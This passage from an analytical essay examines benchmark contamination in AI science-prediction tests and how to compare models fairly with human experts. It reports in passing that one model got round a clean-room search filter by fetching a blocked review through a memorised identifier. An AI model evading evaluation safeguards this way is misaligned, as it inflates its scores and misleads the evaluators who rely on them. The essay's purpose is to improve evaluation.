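The simplest explanation is that the models had memorised few of the papers. CUSP's timing questions support this. In these, the model predicts when an advance will appear, and an answer that is *d* months off scores exp(−0.1*d*). GPT-5.4 averaged about 0.23 on events from before its cutoff, roughly the score for being 15 months off, and did slightly better on events from after it. A model that had memorised the papers should have dated them more accurately. But because the questions ask for a prediction, the model may have given a future date even when it had memorised the real one.

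A small drop can still hide a fair amount of memory. With unrestricted web search, GPT-5.4 got 96% of a sample of these items right. Suppose that remembering a paper helps as much as finding it, and that GPT-5.4 remembered a share *r* of the papers from before its cutoff. Then:

> 96*r* + 79.2(1 − *r*) = 83.0, so *r* ≈ 23%

So a drop of under four points is compatible with GPT-5.4 remembering nearly a quarter of the older papers.

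The drop could also be small because the options are easy whether or not the model has seen the paper. If a model can pick out the correct answer from its wording, it will do so for papers from before and after the cutoff, and memory can raise its score only on the remaining questions. Testing the model on the options without the questions, for both sets of papers, would help to separate these explanations.

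The uncertain training cutoff also affects the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its training data ran to July 2025, six of the 14 months counted as after the cutoff fell before it. If events were spread evenly over the months, a measured drop of 6.3 points would then mean a true drop of about 11 points.

Finally, the newer questions may be harder. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have cutoffs earlier than every CUSP event, so their scores could show whether this is true. If they also do worse on events from after August 2025, GPT-5.4's drop at that date isn't evidence of memory.

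### Asking the model what it remembers

A more direct test is to ask the model whether it recognises the paper, but this can cause false alarms. In July 2026, a researcher posted on an online forum about an experiment in which models had to guess the hidden experiments in four AI safety papers. The researcher asked each model whether it recognised the papers, and reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had memorised one of them. A reader pointed out that Haiku was released in October 2025, before that paper existed. Anthropic also lists both models' training data as ending in the summer of 2025, so neither could have been trained on the paper, even though both had answered that they recognised it.

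The researcher accepted the correction and tried another test, giving seven models each paper's title and asking for the authors' surnames. None of the models named any of the disputed paper's six authors. But this test had false alarms too. Three models named four of another paper's five authors, probably because the same team had written a well-known earlier paper on the subject. Others got a surname right by guessing "Li" or "Wang".

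The reader suggested giving the model the title and authors, asking for every detail it can recall, and comparing the answer with the guesses of a model that certainly predates the paper. The comparison helps distinguish recall from guessing. If a model reports that the lamp groups took 38 and 27 minutes to fall asleep, its training data almost certainly included the result. If it reports only that bright light delayed sleep, it could be guessing, and the older model would probably guess the same.

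A correct answer is weak evidence of a leak, because a model can often predict a finding it hasn't seen. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 papers published after its cutoff. It reported no knowledge of the finding for 1,814 of them. Of those that had found an effect, it still got the direction and statistical significance right for 81%. Across all the papers with an effect, its success rate was 85% for July, 82% for August and 83% for September. Leaks would probably have made July noticeably easier than September. The model was mostly good at predicting effects, and it matched only 16% of the null findings.

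Li and colleagues gave low priority to findings that GPT-6 Sol had predicted, because they wanted tasks that an agent would have to solve by analysing data. Even so, models without data or tools passed between 24% and 51% of the final 25 tasks. Testing models this way is a better control than trying to prove that a model has no prior knowledge of the findings.

Researchers can also check whether a model predicts a text suspiciously well, as Luo and colleagues did for BrainBench using file compression. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier results from Pythia, a family of models with fully public training data. Tests based on the probability a model assigns to a text were barely better than chance at identifying passages from that data. The researchers who ran the tests attributed this to the size of the dataset and to training the models on it only about once.

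### Planting a leak to see who finds it

Judging a detection method requires a model whose training data is known to contain the items. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, created this condition with four small models and two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. For each pairing of model and benchmark, they picked 600 questions that were unfamiliar to the model and that it had answered wrongly. They trained the model on 300 of these, then checked which methods could distinguish them from the other 300.

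They scored the methods by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged items that had leaked) with *recall* (the share of leaked items that were flagged):

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If half the items have leaked, flagging every item gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%, so a detection method needs a higher F1 than that to be useful.

| Method | It flags an item if the model... | F1 on MMLU | F1 on HellaSwag |
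|---|---|---|---|
| Cut question | answers correctly from the last seven words | 51–69% | 61–71% |
| Option order | finds the original order the most probable of all 24 | 79–85% | 78–96% |
| Order of two options | finds the original first pair the most probable of 12 | 83–87% | 88–97% |
| Option wording | can reproduce an option | 82–88% | 96–100% |

The cut-question method did worse than flagging everything in four of the eight pairings. The option-wording method did best overall and also works on models whose probabilities are hidden. But the test made leaks easier to detect, because each model was trained on the leaked questions ten times.

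The option-wording method raised many false alarms on MMLU questions about moral scenarios, which all use the same few options, such as "Wrong, Not Wrong". A model can reproduce those options without having seen the question. MedEvidence, whose questions all share five answers, would have the same problem, as would a set of items in the style of the repaired lamp item.

A model can get even a leaked question wrong. Hidayat and colleagues ran the wording method on all of MMLU. DeepSeek-7B got only 39% of the items flagged for it right, while Gemini 2.0 Flash got 96% of its own flagged items right. The flags can't show whether the training data included the answers or just the questions and options.

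All four methods look for a memorised question or its options, so they could catch a leaked benchmark but would miss a leaked paper. To test for a leaked paper, researchers would have to plant the abstracts in the training data and then give the model new questions. *Hubble* (2025) introduces a family of models built for experiments that plant text in training data. Some of its planted test sets are newer than the rest of the training data, so it is less likely that other copies got in by accident.

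### Tests that let the model search

Scientists look things up in their work, so some benchmarks let models search the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, sort the resulting leaks by what the model finds: signs that a page belongs to a benchmark, the text of the question, or the answer itself. They tested a search agent on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and got 98% of those right. For 60 of 100 questions from another old benchmark, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer.

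Wang and colleagues estimate that leaked questions inflated overall scores by no more than 4%, partly because the agent would have answered many of them correctly anyway. The researchers recommend closed test environments, full records of each search and restricted access to the test questions.

A search engine's date filter doesn't reliably keep out pages that reveal the answer. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) describes an audit of Google's "before" filter on 393 forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page that passed the filter contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. Such leaks make a forecaster look much better. The audit measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always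 answering 50% scores 0.25. A model scored 0.24 with leak-free pages and 0.10 with the leakiest ones.

An old page can leak the answer if somebody updates it without changing its date, or if a sidebar links to this week's news. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that a search engine's choice of results can leak information, since the engine may favour pages that turned out to matter. Removing individual pages hardly helps with that. A copy of the web frozen before the cutoff would prevent most of these leaks, if the builder can get one.

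Extra filtering helps, but small leak rates add up. *OracleProto* (2026) reports a check of 10,000 search results that had survived its filter, of which 137, or 1.37%, still gave away something from after the cutoff. If a model reads 50 results for each question and the leaks are independent, the chance of meeting at least one is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.0137)⁵⁰ ≈ 50%

Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, and many won't reveal the answer, so the share of spoiled questions should be lower, though it could still be far above 1.37%.

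BioStudyBench's agents can use databases of papers and download public data from approved sites, but they have no general web search. The tools block each task's source paper, and none of the 8,071 records they returned had a date after the cutoff.

### SciConBench's clean room

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, try to let an agent search the web without finding the published answer. Their benchmark, SciConBench, has more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews. The agent searches for studies and writes a conclusion. A language model then compares that conclusion with the reviewers' conclusion fact by fact, again using F1.

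The researchers put a filter between the agent and the web, a setup they call the clean room. The filter removes search results from the Cochrane review database, results whose titles contain "Cochrane" or the review's title, and anything published after the review. When the agent opens a page, the filter also checks the text for "Cochrane" and the review's title. The researchers checked 150 outputs by hand and found that the filter had caught about 97% of the leaks, including every copy of the target review. The leaks it missed were indirect, such as news reports about a review.

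Every system's F1 score fell in the clean room, by between 0.020 and 0.172. OpenAI's o3-deep-research fell from 0.508 to 0.337. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 without any tools, 0.382 with open search and 0.297 in the clean room, so it lost nearly all its benefit from searching. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent skill came from finding the published answer. They are probably right, but about 7% of what the filter blocked was harmless, so the loss of useful evidence may explain a little of the drop. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, scored 0.411 in the clean room.

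Two gaps remained. Cochrane updates its reviews, so a model can still find an earlier version that has a different title but much the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also used a review's identifier, memorized in training, to fetch the text from a different database. Jung and colleagues have since blocked that route, but the case shows that search and memory can't be controlled separately.

The main comparison uses 268 reviews published after January 2025, which Jung and colleagues give as the latest cutoff among their original models. They write that none of those models could have trained on the reviews. But one of the models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic's July 2025 date undermines that claim too.

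### Private items or checkable ones

The surest way to keep an answer from a model is never to publish it. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) combines 100 public tasks from published papers with 16 private ones from unpublished experiments. No model can have read the private results in a paper, but outsiders can't check them. With only 16 items, a test scored right or wrong would also have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. And anyone who tests a model through its developer's service has to send the private questions to that company.

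A builder can publish half the items and keep the other half private until replacements are ready. If both halves come from the same pool, a model that does much better on the public half probably had access to those items beforehand. Outsiders can inspect the public half right away and the private half once it has been replaced.

SciConBench's public dashboard instead adds a panel of new reviews each month. It tests newly released models on a fixed core set plus up to four recent panels, and it tests the same three control models on every panel. If the controls' scores drop one month, the new reviews are probably harder, so a newer model's drop that month doesn't necessarily mean that it had memorised the older reviews.

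If models are asked to predict results that nobody knows yet, the questions can be published for others to check without giving away the answers. CUSP includes a set of such questions, which Wu and colleagues call a time capsule. One asked when AI agents would reach 83% on a test of computer use. Agents reached that score in May 2026, earlier than every model had predicted. A benchmark builder could do the same with registered trials by publishing the questions and the models' answers immediately, then scoring the answers when the results arrive. But trials often take years, and the models may have been withdrawn by then.

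## Comparing models with human experts on the same questions

A benchmark builder needs a human baseline to tell whether a score of 60% on items a model has never seen is impressive or poor. The choice of people can easily change the gap between the model and human scores by 15 points.

A paper using the lamp item could count a professor who runs trials of light therapy, a neurologist who treats strokes and a doctoral student in vision science all as "neuroscience experts". Suppose each of them knows 50% of the answers in their own subfield and 20% elsewhere, and guesses the rest from four options. They would average 62.5% if every item came from their own subfield, but 46.8% if only three in ten did. A model that scores above 62.5% has outdone people who work on the problem, while one that scores between the two figures may only have read more widely than any one person can.

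*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines and finds the usual methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that models outperform people. It offers a reporting checklist that covers a baseline's design, recruitment, testing, analysis and write-up.

Experts who are unpaid, tired or in a hurry may pick answers at random, which lowers the human score. If careful experts would get 70% on a four-option test but a fifth of the answers are random picks, the group scores 61%. Paying for correct answers and setting a generous time limit reduce this problem.

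Scientists normally look things up. If the test bars references, it partly measures their memory, but if they can search freely, they may find the paper a question came from. Either rule is defensible as long as the model is tested under the same one.

When people skip items, their score on the ones they answer can be higher than their score on the full set would have been. Suppose they answer 70 of 100 items and get 67% of them right, but would have got only 40% of the other 30 right. Their score on the full set would have been 59%. The simplest remedy is to score the model on the same 70 items.

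If five people answer two-option items, make their mistakes independently, and are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote's accuracy falls to 32%. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on surprising findings, where most experts expect the wrong result.

### Where SciPredict's experts won and lost

For SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues recruited experts who had not written the tasks. About three-quarters had doctorates. The percentages in the paper are consistent with 39 experts and one answer to each of the 405 tasks, so each expert probably answered about ten.

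The experts got 20.25% of the tasks right, and the 15 models got between 14.65% and 25.27%. Six models beat the experts and nine didn't. That looks like a tie, but the breakdown is much less even:

| Tasks | Experts | Gemini 3 Pro (best model) | Average of the 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 405 | 20.2% | 25.3% | 19.5% |
| Biology, 203 | 23.2% | 24.5% | 20.1% |
| Physics, 100 | 26.0% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
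| Chemistry, 102 | 8.8% | 26.1% | 18.1% |
| Multiple choice, 162 | 26.5% | 36.2% | 26.1% |
| Numerical, 112 | 8.9% | 12.8% | 12.9% |
| Free response, 131 | 22.1% | 22.4% | 17.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro's 5-point lead over the experts comes almost entirely from chemistry, where the experts got only 9 tasks right. In biology and physics, the experts beat the average model and roughly tied with the best one. If the experts had done as well in chemistry as in biology, they would have scored about 24% overall.

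Poor matching of experts to questions might explain the chemistry result. Sehwag and colleagues write that the experts answered questions within their area of active research, but the backgrounds they list fit the questions more loosely. The listed fields include education technology for questions on catalysis, oceanography for genetics, and zoology for quantum physics. Some of these people may have had a second specialty. But the matching looks just as loose in physics, which was the experts' best subject, so poor matching can't fully explain the chemistry result.

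The experts' multiple-choice score of 26.5% is even odder. These items have three or four options, so blind guessing should get 25% to 33% if each has one key. The same experts got 22% of the free-response tasks, which had no options to guess from. The two sets contain different experiments, so the multiple-choice ones may have been harder to predict. The distractors may also have been too effective at misleading the experts. Reviewers had checked that each distractor followed from a reasonable but incorrect assumption. That is good practice, but people who share the assumption will pick the distractor and do worse than someone who guesses.

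The experts then saw the background notes and answered every question again. Their total rose from 82 correct answers to 85. Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice score rose from 36% to 42%, and its lead in that format grew from 10 points to 15. However, the experts were revising answers they had already written down and justified, while the models started afresh. People tend to stick with a first answer, so the experts' gain probably understates how much the notes would have helped an expert who saw them from the start.

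### Knowing which predictions to trust

Sehwag and colleagues also asked the experts and the models to rate each task's *feasibility* from 1 (nobody could predict the outcome without running the experiment) to 5 (the outcome is very feasible to predict). Experts were right about 5% of the time on tasks they rated 1 and about 80% of the time on tasks they rated 5. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

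This difference may matter more to a laboratory than the overall scores. A scientist who is usually wrong but knows which predictions are safe can skip a few unnecessary experiments, whereas a model that is right slightly more often but equally confident in every prediction can't help anyone decide which ones to skip.

The 80% figure covers only a small part of the benchmark. Experts scored 20% overall, so if they got at least 5% of the tasks right at every other rating, they gave a 5 to at most about a fifth of the tasks. If they gave a 5 to 40 tasks, the margin of error on the 80% would be about 12 points. The rise from 5% to 80% is too large to be due to chance, but the 80% is a rough estimate.

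One expert's answer shows how earlier measurements can help someone judge whether a result is predictable. The task asked for a ratio measured in collisions between gold nuclei. The expert noted that an earlier phase of the same experiment had found about 0.4, answered 0.4, and rated the outcome very feasible to predict. The answer was at the top of the accepted range, 0.25 to 0.40. The expert cited the earlier papers by figure number and so evidently could consult them, whereas Sehwag and colleagues had switched off web search for the models. Part of the experts' better judgement may therefore have come from checking whether somebody had already measured something similar. Anyone free to search could also have found the source paper, which would have made its result seem very predictable.

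Models were also more accurate on the tasks that experts had rated as more feasible, but the models' own feasibility ratings did not predict their accuracy. Some models' ratings barely varied. Qwen 3 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave an average feasibility rating of 4.6 out of 5 and got 17% of the tasks right. A laboratory could ask a specialist which outcomes are predictable and then have a model predict them, but it would still have to pay the specialist.

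Models aren't always this bad at estimating their own accuracy. For CUSP, Wu and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a probability, which allows a stricter check than a five-point scale. They sorted the answers into ten confidence bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. This average is called the *expected calibration error*, and a perfect score is zero.

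| Model, on CUSP's multiple-choice items | Average confidence | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 82% | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 72% | 1 point |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 53% | 35 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took both tests, was almost perfectly calibrated on these items, but its ratings on SciPredict were a poor guide to its accuracy. On CUSP's yes-or-no questions, both it and GPT-5.4 did no better than chance and were badly overconfident. So calibration depends on the questions as well as the model, and SciPredict's flat line doesn't show that models in general can't tell which of their predictions are more likely to be right.

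### CUSP's human lead over GPT-4o

People did much better than GPT-4o in Wu and colleagues' comparison, which used 100 events from AI research. Both received the same evidence from a web search limited to earlier material. People got 67% of the multiple-choice questions right, and GPT-4o got 40%. On yes-or-no questions, the scores were 73% and 52.5%. People also dated the advances more accurately, scoring 0.65 against 0.54, which corresponds to being off by roughly four months rather than six.

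Wu and colleagues conclude that the task can't be too hard in itself, since people managed it with the same information. GPT-4o and the people received the same packets but started with different knowledge. GPT-4o's training data stopped in October 2023, while the people took part after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip any item whose paper, result or event they recognised.

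That rule excludes specific memories but not general hindsight. One CUSP item concerns GLM-4.5, a language model from August 2025, and the correct answer is a design that activates only part of the network at a time. An AI researcher who had never heard of GLM-4.5 might still know that this design became popular, which a forecaster in 2023 couldn't have known. The researcher would have no reason to skip the item. Wu and colleagues concede that some familiarity with published work may remain. In a field that changes as fast as AI, this could account for a good part of the lead.

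GPT-4o was also a weak model to compare with the experts. OpenAI released it in 2024, and it ranked fourth of the six models on CUSP's multiple-choice items. AI was one of its worst fields. On all 964 multiple-choice items about AI, without evidence packets, GPT-4o scored 45.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 81.7%.

That 81.7% isn't directly comparable with the people's 67%, because it covers different items, most of which predate GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff. A somewhat fairer figure is the 77% that GPT-5.4 scored on multiple-choice items from a sample of 123 events in all fields after that cutoff, using a search tool limited to earlier material. The mix of subjects is still different, but it would be surprising if people kept a 27-point lead, or any lead, over GPT-5.4.

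Running the newest models on the same questions won't settle how they compare with human experts, because the papers may be in their training data. Sehwag and colleagues' SciPredict leaderboard lists the same 15 models as their paper, the newest from December 2025. A clean comparison with current models needs new questions and a new group of experts to answer them.

### Items that favour one side

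The way a builder makes the items can favour people or models, and filtering is the clearest case. Suppose a builder drafts 1,000 items, half easy and half hard. A model and a group of experts each answer 80% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones correctly, so they tie at 60%.

To make the benchmark challenging, the builder then keeps only the items that the model got wrong, which leaves 100 easy items and 300 hard ones. The model gets none of these right, and the experts get 50%, provided their mistakes are unrelated to the model's among items of similar difficulty. Someone could then report that experts beat AI by 50 points, although neither the experts' ability nor the model's has changed.

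A second model would score about 50% on the same items if its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, and less if the two models tended to make the same mistakes. Such a filter lowers the scores of stronger models less, as it did on the Ukrainian judges' exam. The bias is in the opposite direction if a benchmark builder discards items that experts miss, assuming that those items are faulty.

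Wording cues probably help models more than people. If the options give away the correct answer on a fifth of the items, a test-taker who would otherwise score 60% can gain up to 8 points by spotting the cue. People can spot cues too, but someone who answers only nine or ten items has little chance to notice that the correct answer is usually the longest option. A model may have already learned this pattern from thousands of exam questions. The builder can measure this difference by giving the options-only test to people as well as models.

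Experts do badly on very narrow items that fall even slightly outside their subfield. One SciPredict task is to give the average time, in seconds, that a fast electrical process takes when light hits a bismuth vanadate electrode. The answer is 0.0022, give or take 0.002. A chemist who works on polymer coatings would have little basis for choosing between a microsecond and a second, while a model's training data may have included typical values. Questions like this help to explain why the experts got only 10 of the 112 numerical tasks right. They are fair for someone who works on such electrodes, but a benchmark builder who can't recruit that person should leave them out of the human comparison.

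### Why the results point in different directions

Models beat experts by 18 points on BrainBench. The two groups scored about the same on SciPredict, and people outscored models by 27 points in CUSP's human study. Possible explanations for these differences include the age of the models, the format, the information each side received, and the distractors.

The models' age explains much of the human lead on CUSP. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 scored 36 points apart on the AI items, which is more than that lead. But age can't explain the BrainBench result, because those models were older than GPT-4o and still beat the experts. SciPredict's models were much newer than BrainBench's and only matched the experts.

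Question format has some effect on the comparison. On SciPredict, Gemini 3 Pro led the experts by 10 points on multiple choice and by almost nothing on free response. The average model did about 5 points better against the experts on multiple choice than on free response. These differences could reflect different experiments as much as different formats, because only the models answered the multiple-choice questions again without their options. Format can't explain why the BrainBench and CUSP results disagree, since people and models chose among options on both.

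Extra information doesn't consistently help models more than experts, or experts more than models. SciPredict's background notes helped models more. CUSP's human study had no group that worked without the evidence packets, so we don't know how much the packets helped people. In a separate run on 500 events from all fields, GPT-4o's multiple-choice score rose from 54% to 59% with a date-limited search, a difference that could be due to chance.

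The distractors are the best explanation for BrainBench's large gap between models and human experts. Scoring edited abstracts by perplexity may have rewarded a sensitivity to wording that people don't have. Models without extra training did much worse on Wen and colleagues' pairs of real ideas. SciPredict's distractors seem to have misled the experts in particular.

The three results probably have different causes: edited text on BrainBench, an old model and hindsight on CUSP, and on SciPredict the experts' poor results in chemistry, which cancelled out their lead over the average model in other fields. This is partly guesswork, because no two of these studies used the same people, models or findings. To test it directly, researchers could write up each of 200 recent findings twice, once as a pair of abstracts and once as a question with four matched outcomes. The same models and specialists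 would answer both kinds of question, but no specialist would see the same finding twice. If the models led only on the abstracts, we would know that the distractors had caused their lead.

### Checking a gap against chance

A gap between model and expert scores should be tested against chance before it is explained. Sehwag and colleagues report Gemini 3 Pro's score as 25.27% plus or minus 1.92, but that range shows only how much the score varied over three runs on the same tasks. It doesn't include the variation that would come from choosing a different set of 405 tasks or different experts.

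A rough margin of error for the gap between people and a model is:

> margin ≈ 2 × √( p(1 − p)/N + q(1 − q)/N + s²/P )

Here *p* is the people's accuracy, *q* is the model's, *N* is the number of items and *P* is the number of people. The last term allows for differences in skill among the experts, and *s* is the standard deviation of their true accuracies. Researchers seldom report *s*, so the table uses an assumed value of 10 percentage points. It also uses an assumed five people for CUSP's study, because Wu and colleagues don't give the number. The margin for BrainBench is calculated as if the experts had given 200 answers rather than 1,011, so it is too wide if anything.

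| Comparison | Items | People | Gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPredict, best model | 405 | 39 | 5 points | 7 points |
| CUSP, GPT-4o | 100 | 5 (assumed) | 27 points | 16 points |
| BrainBench, average model | 200 | 171 | 18 points | 9 points |

Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the experts could therefore be luck. The evidence for a real lead is even weaker than it looks in the table, because Gemini 3 Pro was the best of 15 models, and the top score in a group that size is likely to be a lucky one. The gaps on CUSP and BrainBench are too large for chance to explain, so the arguments there are about what the gaps mean.

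The last term in the formula also shows why adding items isn't enough. The margin can't fall below about 9 points with five people, or about 3 points with 39, however many items they answer.

Because the model and the experts answer the same items, anyone with the individual answers can run a more sensitive test that counts only the items one side got right and the other got wrong. On SciPredict, Gemini 3 Pro got about 102 tasks right and the experts got 82. If 20 of these were the same tasks, the model alone was right on 82 and the experts alone on 62. The difference of 20 would then fail the test, because its margin of error is 2 × √(82 + 62), or 24 tasks. If they had 50 tasks in common, the counts would be 52 and 32, and the same difference would pass, because the margin would be about 18. The result therefore depends on the overlap, which can't be worked out from the average scores. This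 test doesn't account for differences between experts, so it suits a claim about these 39 people better than one about experts in general.

### What a fair comparison should report

Readers can judge a claim that a model beats experts, or loses to them, only if the researchers publish the following:

- the number of people, how many items each one answered, and the share of those items in that person's own subfield;
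- the pay, the time limit and the time people actually took;
- what each side could look up, and the latest date from which each could have known anything relevant;
- how many items people skipped, and the model's score on the ones they answered;
- the average individual score, with any majority vote next to it;
- which models the researchers chose before they saw any scores, and each one's knowledge cutoff;
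- any filtering of the items, with the names of the models or the qualifications of the people whose answers decided what stayed in;
- separate results for each field and format, and options-only accuracy for people as well as models;
- the gap with a margin of error that allows for both the items and the people;
- every individual answer, with names removed, so that others can run the paired test.
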